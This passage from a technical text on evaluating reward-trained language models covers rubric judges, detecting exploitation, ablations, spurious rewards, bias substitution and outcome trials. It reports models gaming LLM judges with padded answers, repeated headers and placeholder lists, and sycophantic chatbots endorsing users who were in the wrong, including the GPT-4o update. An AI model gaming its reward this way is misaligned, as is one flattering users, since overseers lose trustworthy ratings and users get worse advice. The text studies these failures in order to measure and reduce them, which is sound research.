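| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this reversal. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

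A better judge can't fix this, because the judge is applying the rubric correctly. Koretz (2005) argues similarly in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a school test to the curriculum has many advantages but does not by itself prevent score inflation.

The results without the rubric also depend on the judges' instructions, which were far from neutral. They told the judges to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness gave 7 for no errors, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four and 1 for five or more. An answer with one false claim out of 20 therefore earns a 5, while an answer with three false claims out of 60 earns a 3, although the error rate is the same. In the researchers' data, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain a larger number of false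 claims, but not a larger proportion.

Three false claims may well be worse for a patient than one, so the lower score is defensible. But that score partly measures length, which the conciseness score already covers. On HealthBench's questions, where answers grew by about two thirds instead of nearly tripling, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. A developer who uses this method should write instructions that fit the target quality before seeing any results, and try a second wording to check whether the preference holds.

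### When two score curves diverge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, look for exploitation by comparing how two judges' scores change during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. Claude was the reference judge and was too expensive to use for training, at about 20 times the cost of GPT-4o-mini. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2% and started to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a separate run on science questions, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak.

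They argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't cause this. If a judge's score equals true quality plus a constant b, then b cancels when we subtract an early score from a later one. A harsh judge's curve is lower throughout, but it still rises and falls with quality. Klein and colleagues make an argument of the same form about pupils' effort on NAEP.

A widening gap between the training judge's score and the reference judge's score is weak evidence of exploitation, because the gap can widen even when neither judge's error rates change. Suppose each judge approves a fixed share T of the criteria that are met and a fixed share F of those that aren't. When the share of criteria met changes, the judge's score changes by that amount times T − F. If the share met rises from 20% to 40%, the score from a training judge with T = 95% and F = 5% rises from 23% to 41%, while the score from a reference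 judge with T = 70% and F = 10% rises from 22% to 34%. The gap grows from 1 point to 7 without any exploitation. But if these rates stay fixed and both judges approve met criteria more often than unmet ones, their scores can't move in opposite directions.

They can if the judges' errors depend on style and the style changes during training. In this invented example, the training judge adds 10 points to any answer with long lists and the reference judge takes 10 points away:

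| | Early in training | Late in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Answers with long lists | 20% | 80% | +60 |
| Training judge's score | 42 | 50 | +8 |
| Reference judge's score | 38 | 34 | −4 |

The curves diverge just as they would if the model were getting worse, even though quality has improved slightly and neither judge's preferences have changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out this kind of bias. The concern is realistic because medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with the weak one.

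In Yang and colleagues' study, the decline seems real, because the late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer in the science run hit the length limit. A judge that marks such answers down is probably right. When the answers are less obviously bad, a developer can repeat the plain-style comparison, with its control, on early and late answers. If the decline disappears only in the plain style, the judge was probably reacting to style.

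Yang and colleagues' remedy, also called Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't count on any one criterion being rewarded. They compared ordinary training with a version that drops about half the criteria. After 600 steps, the two judges credited these shares of criteria:

| | Medicine, ordinary | Medicine, dropout | Science, ordinary | Science, dropout |
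|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credited by the training judge | 87.7% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Credited by the reference judge | 48.7% | 52.3% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Credited only by the training judge | 41.5% | 37.9% | 43.4% | 34.7% |

The training judge rated the two versions almost equally, but the reference judge rated the answers of the model trained with dropout as more substantive. The science result is more convincing than the medical one. When the researchers repeated the medical dropout run for one smaller model with the same settings, the average reference scores late in training differed by 3.1 points (23.1% and 26.2%), nearly as much as the 3.6-point difference in medicine here. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single run of each kind.

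### Mistakes that judges share

Grading again with reference judges can't reveal a trick that also fools them. Suppose exploitation adds 10 points to a system's training score, 6 from tricks that fool only the training judge and 4 from tricks that fool every judge. Comparing the training judge's scores with the reference judges' scores would expose the 6 points, but the other 4 would still look like real capability.

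Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of unmet criteria and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of them. If they all miss the same 10%, perhaps because the same medical myth appears in all their training data, three judges are no better than one.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which is scored out of 100 and gives equal weight to the criteria that experts passed and those they failed. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by this test it was about as good as the judges checking it. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

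In a separate comparison, each member of the panel agreed with the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. Judges that agree this closely with each other, and noticeably less with experts, may share some mistakes, although percentage agreement and macro-F1 aren't directly comparable and experts also disagree with each other. The weak and strong training judges failed in the same proportions, which also suggests that judges tend to make similar mistakes.

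The expert comparison used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to satisfy these rubrics. A judge that grades ordinary answers well may be less reliable when a model has learned through training to exploit its weaknesses, so experts should also check the judge's grades on the new system's answers.

### Choosing a reference judge

A reference judge should come from a different model family than the training judge, because related models are more likely to share blind spots. Yang and colleagues checked an OpenAI judge with one from Anthropic. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges from three companies, but one of them, GPT-5.4, came from OpenAI, as did both training judges. Since only unanimous rejections count toward the exploitation rate, any mistake that GPT-5.4 shared with a training judge would have lowered the rate.

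The judge should also be unrelated to the systems it grades, since LLM judges tend to overrate related models. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to judge smaller models from the same Qwen3-VL family, which could have inflated the grades. When both systems are versions of one assistant, a related judge may overrate both, and some of the bias will cancel. Some will remain if the new version writes more like the judge, for example because its developer trained it on the judge's answers.

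A judge also stops being independent once a developer uses its scores to make choices. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints by the reference score is a mild form of best-of-n sampling, and it favours checkpoints whose errors the reference judge misses. The developer should reserve another judge for the final system.

Missing grades can also distort a comparison, as they did with Kentucky's excluded pupils. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with science experts, GPT-5.4 has 3,170 verdicts and Claude Opus 4.6 has 2,968. A gap like that does little harm if the verdicts are missing at random. But if a judge fails to return a verdict more often on long answers, the wordier system will be missing more verdicts, so the developer should count missing verdicts separately for each system.

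### Experts and their tools

Human experts can catch mistakes that all the judges share, but their time is scarce. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used a small amount of expert time to build an LLM judge. Experts at the investment company Vanguard graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric for the judge and checked its grades against expert grades they had held back. They then used the judge for training. A developer could build a reference judge the same way, using different experts and examples from those used to build the training reward.

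For both systems, experts should check a random sample of the criteria that every judge credited, as well as the cases where judges disagree. In the earlier invented example, the reference judges confirmed 30% of criteria for the old system and 36% for the new one. Suppose experts find that the answers don't meet 10% of the confirmed criteria for the old system and 15% for the new one. The confirmed shares fall to 27% and 30.6%, and the gain shrinks from 6 points to 3.6. If the experts check 400 criteria from each system, chance could move the difference between those two error rates by nearly 5 points, so the developer would need a larger sample to be sure of the correction.

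Experts also make mistakes, especially outside their specialty or when short of time. They will catch more errors if they can search the medical literature, run the code or open the sources an answer cites. An AI tool can help by listing an answer's factual claims for the expert to check one by one. But the tool may leave out a misleading claim, and an expert who reads its assessment first may adopt it. Experts should therefore read the whole answer and record their own assessment before they see the tool's. To test whether a tool helps, the developer can plant known errors in some answers and compare how many the experts find with and without it.

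## Retraining with part of the reward changed

OpenAI suspected that several training changes had combined to make its April 2025 GPT-4o update sycophantic. One way to test such a suspicion is to repeat the training run without the thumbs-up reward, change nothing else, and compare the two models. This test, called an *ablation*, requires control over training, so in practice only the developer or someone working with an open model can do it.

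If the new model wins 62% of its comparisons with the old one, and a version trained without the thumbs-up reward wins 57%, then 5 of the new model's 12 points above 50% depended on that reward. Those 5 points may still reflect better answers, since users click thumbs-up for clear explanations as well as for flattery. So the developer also has to check the answers from both new versions against an answer key or have independent judges rate them.

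Instead of removing a part of the reward, a developer can train on that part alone, or shuffle its scores at random among the answers to each prompt. Many training methods divide rewards by their spread, so removing one of two unrelated parts that vary equally makes the other count for about 41% more. Shuffling the part's scores destroys the information in them but leaves the other part's weight roughly unchanged.

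### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used ablations to find out how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. They started from 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had learned to imitate example answers (the "supervised" models) and applied RLHF in three settings:

- *WebGPT*: long answers to general questions, with about 19,600 human comparisons.
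- *Stack*: technical questions from Stack Exchange, with 100,000 pairs of answers ranked by upvotes.
- *RLCD*: conversations, with 40,000 pairs in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful.

They first sorted the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward model's score rose within each band. They averaged these rises, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Any remaining gain came from answers moving to longer bands.

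They then retrained the supervised models with a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. A set of LLM judges compared the results with the supervised model's answers on 500 prompts per setting:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
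|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, supervised → RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate when choosing the longest of 8 supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced most or all of the improvement in every setting. With 500 comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about four points, so the small differences between the length-only reward and ordinary RLHF could be due to chance.

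The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable, because RLHF lengthened those answers so much that few length bands contained both old and new ones. When Singhal and colleagues trained with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share rose to 15%.

The answer lengths suggest that the judges weren't simply favoring long answers. On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from ordinary RLHF, and they won nearly as often. Choosing the longest of eight supervised answers gave an average of 141 tokens but no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to add description to reach the target length. Some of the gain from the length-only reward may therefore have been real. The experiment's clearest result is that the policies gained little from the learned reward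 models that they couldn't get from a token count.

Those reward models were weak. The WebGPT one matched the human choice 61.5% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have matched it 55.7% of the time. Singhal and colleagues also tried balancing the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and won 57% of its comparisons with ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the policy trained on balanced data won only 44%.

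The exact shares are now mainly of historical interest, since some newer reward models penalise length instead of rewarding it. Later experiments have also shown that ablations are harder to interpret than they seemed in 2023, because training can raise scores even when the reward contains no information, and removing the reward for one bias can strengthen another.

### Gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Its accuracy then rose by these amounts:

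| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards with no useful information about correctness mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo2 models, and made some of them worse.

The researchers traced much of the Qwen gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, although the model had no way to run it. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the others. Training with the coin-toss reward raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%.

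Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because of clipping, a step in the training method, GRPO, that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Random rewards favour and penalise each kind of answer equally often, so without clipping their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping prevents them from cancelling completely because it favours tokens that were already likely. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

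*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, describes two rival explanations from other researchers. The first is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The second is that stronger models generally benefit more from random rewards, and the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against the first explanation and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are.

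Memorisation can't fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found similar gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 7B, saved 5 billion training tokens apart, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier version's rose by 2.9. The effect therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on which answers happen to earn a reward.

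The prompt also affected the results. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

### What a control run should look like

These results mean that the starting model alone is not an adequate baseline for judging a reward. In the Qwen experiment, the model trained with the correct reward scored 29.1 points higher than the starting model, but only 7.7 points higher than the model trained with the coin-toss reward. Those 7.7 points are the part of the gain that depended on rewarding correct answers. A developer can run the same control for helpfulness by shuffling the whole reward among the answers to each prompt. If the new model beats the starting model 62% of the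 time and the model trained on shuffled rewards beats it 54% of the time, then 4 of the 12 points above 50% didn't depend on anything the reward model had learned from raters.

Those 4 points could still reflect real capability. A model's answers improve if random rewards make it use a method that works, but the gain should disappear on new questions if they make it recite memorised solutions. Shao and colleagues tested this on the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems postdate the models' training data. The correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, so they don't show how large the effect would be for helpfulness ratings.

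Some of the apparent gain may come from testing the old system badly. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models, and concluded that their starting accuracy was probably underestimated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similar discrepancies between official or standardised results and the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues. Before comparing two systems, a developer should therefore look for the prompt that works best for the old one.

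A control also needs several runs. When Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo version on the earlier version's answers, one run took it from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. A developer whose only control was that run would conclude that the real reward had done nothing. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing training methods on several model families, since a result on Qwen may not hold for other families.

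### Removing one bias and getting another

An ablation assumes that changing one part of the reward affects only the behaviour which that part encouraged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can fail. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

training reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100).

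They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another had to score 4 points higher to earn the same reward. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the averages changed as follows:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
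| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | unchanged | unchanged |

The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

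Removing the reward for one surface feature pushes the policy to exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call *bias substitution*. For example, reward models tend to give lower scores to expressions of doubt, which also make a response longer. Penalizing each word therefore increases the reward for leaving them out.

That explanation accounts for the rise in confidence better than for the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may be less accurate because the model reasons less before answering. A further ablation could test this by training the same model only to meet a 170-token length target, with no reward model. If accuracy fell just as far, brevity would be enough to explain the fall.

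A length penalty could favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the Llama experiment, however, the length penalty had no clear effect on how often the model gave in to users.

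Retraining with a length penalty may not show a developer how much of a rated gain came from length, because the retrained model may appeal to raters in other ways. If the penalty lowers a new model's win rate from 62% to 58%, the 4-point drop may combine a 7-point loss from shorter answers with a 3-point gain from sounding more certain.

### Four outcomes that look alike in an audit

Developers often test such a fix without training a new policy. They take a fixed set of answers, score them with the old and the corrected reward, and check that the corrected scores no longer follow length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this kind of audit can't show whether the fix will work. They classify fixes by how the policy trained with the corrected reward differs from the one trained with the original:

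| | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Successful fix | Contaminated success |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

If quality doesn't change, the fix either had no effect or produced a neutral substitution. By the theorem, all four outcomes in the table can occur with exactly the same audit results, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the audit. The audit shows what the reward favours, but the outcome also depends on which features tend to occur together in the starting model's own answers, and a fixed set of answers from elsewhere contains no information about that.

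In symbols, let φ₁ be an answer's length, φ₂ its confidence and q its true quality. Let r be the original reward and r′ the corrected one, and let π and π′ be the policies trained on them from the same starting model. The outcome depends on two changes,

Δ₂ = E[φ₂ under π′] − E[φ₂ under π],

Δq = E[q under π′] − E[q under π].

An audit score B can be any quantity calculated from the joint distribution of r, r′, q and the features over the audit answers. By the theorem, there are four starting models that have the same value for every such B, but whose trained policies fall in four different cells of the table based on Δ₂ and Δq.

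The proof is an example. Let the original reward be r = φ₁ + φ₂ + q, which overvalues length (φ₁) and confidence (φ₂), and let the corrected reward be r′ = φ₂ + q. Suppose the three features are independent in the audit answers, with mean 0 and variance 1. The corrected reward is then independent of length in those answers, so the fix looks perfect.

The starting model's answers have the same means and variances and are normally distributed, but their features are correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence, and σ the correlation between length and quality. (Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.) As in the covariance theorem for sycophancy, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β). For a normal distribution and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, this moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided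 by β. Before the correction, average confidence is therefore (ρ + 1)/β and average quality is (σ + 1)/β. After it, both are 1/β. The changes are

Δ₂ = −ρ/β and Δq = −σ/β.

With β = 1, four starting models give the four outcomes. (The published proof uses positive values of ρ. Negative ones work equally well and match the Llama experiment, where confidence rose.)

| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
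|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's longer answers tend to be more cautious and slightly better, so rewarding length also held confidence down and raised quality. When the reward for length is removed, confidence rises and quality falls, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

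Sampling answers from both trained policies solves the problem because it lets the developer measure Δ₂ and Δq directly. The developer has to track several features, because they can't tell a successful fix from a contaminated one, or overcorrection from substitution, by quality alone. The result applies only to the features they track.

If the audit answers come from the starting model and β is known, the developer can weight each answer by e^(reward/β) to predict both changes without retraining. The prediction becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

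### Thirty published fixes

The same gap appears with real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method for removing the correlation between score and answer length by adjusting scores after the fact. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval's prompts, the average correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and best-of-n sampling choose among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, the four most recent reward models gave shorter answers higher scores after the adjustment. For three of them, the new bias was larger than the old one. In one case, best-of-n accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped by 3.6 points.

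They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without creating another. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though two of these failures appeared only in the new tests. One of those two was Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a feature's direction from a reward model's activations. It still improved quality with four of the five reward models. Another 12 works found that the trained policy had improved but didn't track a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in the trained policy's quality. The published results are therefore not enough to tell whether the fixes worked.

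Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks, which apply equally to a developer who changes a reward in order to study it:

- Use the changed reward in a short training run or in best-of-n sampling, and compare the resulting answers with those from the original reward. The judge of quality should be independent of both rewards.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever of them the change was meant to affect.
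- Report the spread of the reward scores before and after. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as doubling β.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- If quality falls, try removing only part of the reward for the feature. If a partial removal improves on the original reward, the full removal went too far. If none does, the feature was probably carrying useful information.

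### Why the parts need not add up

Suppose a reward model has learned to favour both length and a confident tone. A developer trains four models, with the reward for each feature either present or removed, and measures each model's lead over the old system:

| Features still rewarded | Lead in points |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Length only | 9 |
| Confidence only | 8 |
| Both | 10 |

Together, the two features add 8 points. Removing only length from the full reward lowers the gain by 2 points, and removing only confidence lowers it by 1, a total of 3. Adding only length to the reward with neither feature raises the gain by 7 points, and adding only confidence raises it by 6, a total of 13. The effects overlap because either feature is enough to win most of the available votes, and a policy that can't use one will rely more on the other. A developer who tried only the two removals would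 conclude that 7 of the 10 points had nothing to do with length or confidence, when the correct figure is 2.

The opposite happens when two parts work only in combination. In Singhal and colleagues' RLCD setting, the model trained on the length-only reward won 64% of comparisons with the usual KL penalty and 51% without it, even though its answers were much longer without the penalty. The penalty alone would leave the supervised model unchanged, at 50%, so the length reward added 14 points with the penalty and 1 point without it. Shao and colleagues found a similar effect in an OLMo2 model. It got worse when they rewarded answers for using the requested format, but gained 8.9 points when answers also had to avoid Python to get the reward.

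A common solution is the *Shapley value*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It adds the parts in every possible order and gives each part its average contribution:

value of part i = average over all orders of [v(earlier parts and i) − v(earlier parts)],

where v is the lead of the model trained with those parts. In the table, length adds 7 points when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its value is 4.5. Confidence adds 6 or 1, so its value is 3.5. The two values sum to 8, as they should, and neither depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

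However, the averages don't show the overlap. A developer who removes length because it is "worth 4.5 points" will see the lead fall by only 2. In the RLCD case, the Shapley value would assign 6.5 points to the KL penalty, although the penalty alone achieves nothing. With two parts, the method splits their interaction equally, the same convention that came up in dividing a gain between content and presentation.

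The Shapley values also depend on how the developer lists the parts of the reward. Suppose the reward for length has two interchangeable parts, one for tokens and one for sentences, and either alone has the full effect. If the developer lists them separately, the value of confidence drops from 3.5 to about 2.7 and the two length parts share the other 5.3, even though the models haven't changed. Since v is a lead in ratings, a Shapley value also can't show whether a part made the answers better or only more appealing. The developer can calculate a second set of values from the share of correct answers and compare the two sets.

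The whole table is more informative, or at least the range for each feature, such as 2 to 7 points for length. But the number of combinations doubles with each added part, so five parts need 32 models, or 128 training runs with four seeds each. Looking for interactions with best-of-n sampling takes less compute, because one set of answers can be scored under all 32 rewards without training any models. It won't reproduce the gains that training produces even with random rewards, so the developer should still retrain the combinations that affect the conclusion most.

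## Testing whether higher-rated systems help people more

Retraining can show which part of the reward raised a model's ratings, but it doesn't show whether the model better helps users get what they want, such as a working program, a passed exam or a good decision. To measure that directly, researchers randomly assign users to the old or new system, then record how they rate it and what they achieve with it. If the new system's users give higher ratings but achieve no more, the higher ratings may have little to do with better help.

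### Designing an outcome trial

Users should be assigned to systems at random, because people who choose a new system may differ from those who don't. For example, skilled programmers might switch to a new assistant first, and they would finish more tasks with either one. Each user should also keep the same system, because people take time to learn what an assistant does well. A third group that works without AI shows whether either system helps at all.

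*The RealHumanEval* (2024) describes a platform for such trials in programming. Programmers solve tasks in an online code editor, where they can ask a model questions in a chat window or accept its suggestions as they type. A study on the platform with 243 participants used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of CodeLlama. The researchers designed it to compare the models' benchmark scores, the programmers' preferences and their productivity.

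When the outcome is simply success or failure, the approval identity can split a rise in satisfaction, with the user's success in place of the answer's correctness. Suppose 1,000 people try each system, with these invented results:

| | Old system | New system | Points of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who finish the task | 50% | 55% | 1.8 |
| Satisfied, among those who finish | 80% | 85% | 2.6 |
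| Satisfied, among those who don't | 40% | 55% | 7.1 |
| Satisfied overall | 60% | 71.5% | 11.5 |

Most of the gain in ratings comes from people who failed to finish the task. The new system may have flattered them, or it may have brought them closer to a solution, so researchers should also record partial progress.

Researchers should also count everyone who started. If 100 struggling users gave up on the new system and the researchers left them out, its success rate would appear to be 550 out of 900, or 61%.

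Ratings can also depend on when users give them. A programmer may approve an answer and discover a bug in it hours later. Evaluators can measure how much of the approval lasts by asking for one rating immediately and another after the user has seen the result.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with effects on users in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour.

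In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, and the other was not sycophantic.

Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were with the sycophantic replies:

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Live chat |
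|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, people preferred the sycophantic replies, which made them less willing to put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

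A friendly tone doesn't explain the higher ratings. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and tone had no significant effect on the reply's rated quality or on people's willingness to repair the relationship. People also didn't seem to notice the bias, since they often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest".

Ratings could also change while the text stayed the same. In the second experiment, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but the researchers detected no difference in how much it influenced them.

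The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement discouraging apologies and how much from criticism encouraging them. Also, the main outcomes were intentions, which participants reported soon after a single exchange.

The live chat comes closest to ordinary use, but its results are harder to judge. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues say they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so some participants may have been in the right and had no reason to apologise. The imagined disputes mostly avoid this problem because the forum had already reached a verdict, though its members' standards may differ from other people's.

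### User tests of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran an A/B test of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, in which some users tried the new version while others kept the old one. That comparison is part of the right design, but none of the measures OpenAI lists shows whether the model's advice helped anyone.

The update combined changes in how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

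OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The expert testers who felt something was slightly off didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

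In its first public explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A trial that followed users for several weeks might have revealed the sycophancy, though it would have delayed the launch.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to training and to the system prompt. The later account added several changes to the launch process:

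- Evaluations for sycophancy before each launch.
- Authority to block a launch over the model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.
- More weight for hands-on testing.
- An early test phase for volunteers, in some cases.

These changes should make flattery easier to notice, but OpenAI did not say it would measure what users achieve, apart from a general promise to improve its A/B tests.

### Confidence and time spent

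How sure users feel and how long they spend can be misleading substitutes for outcomes, which are harder to collect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers, but no better at telling which ones were right.

Users who become more confident in a system's answers without getting better at judging them can make worse decisions. Suppose a user acts on any answer that seems at least 70% likely to be right, and longer explanations make more answers seem that likely. The user would have doubted these extra answers more without the longer explanations. If the user has some ability to spot mistakes, the extra answers will therefore be wrong more often than those the user was already acting on.

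People were also less confident when an explanation included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am somewhat sure". This helps users if the system is calibrated.

Users' confidence in their own conclusions is not a reliable measure either. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked facts using retrieved text, AI explanations or both. Even when they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

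Time spent was almost unrelated to accuracy overall, with a correlation of 0.10. For people who saw an ordinary AI explanation without retrieved text, more time went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.54. Extra minutes in a usage log could therefore mean interest, careful checking or confusion.

### Test scores as a substitute

Developers can check, without recruiting users, whether a higher-rated model also does better on tests with known answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) combined 19 tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They compared the results with scores from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judges a model's answers against those of a fixed baseline.

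Their most relevant comparison involves three small models that had learned from example answers. The researchers measured each one before and after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The columns are named after the sets of example answers:

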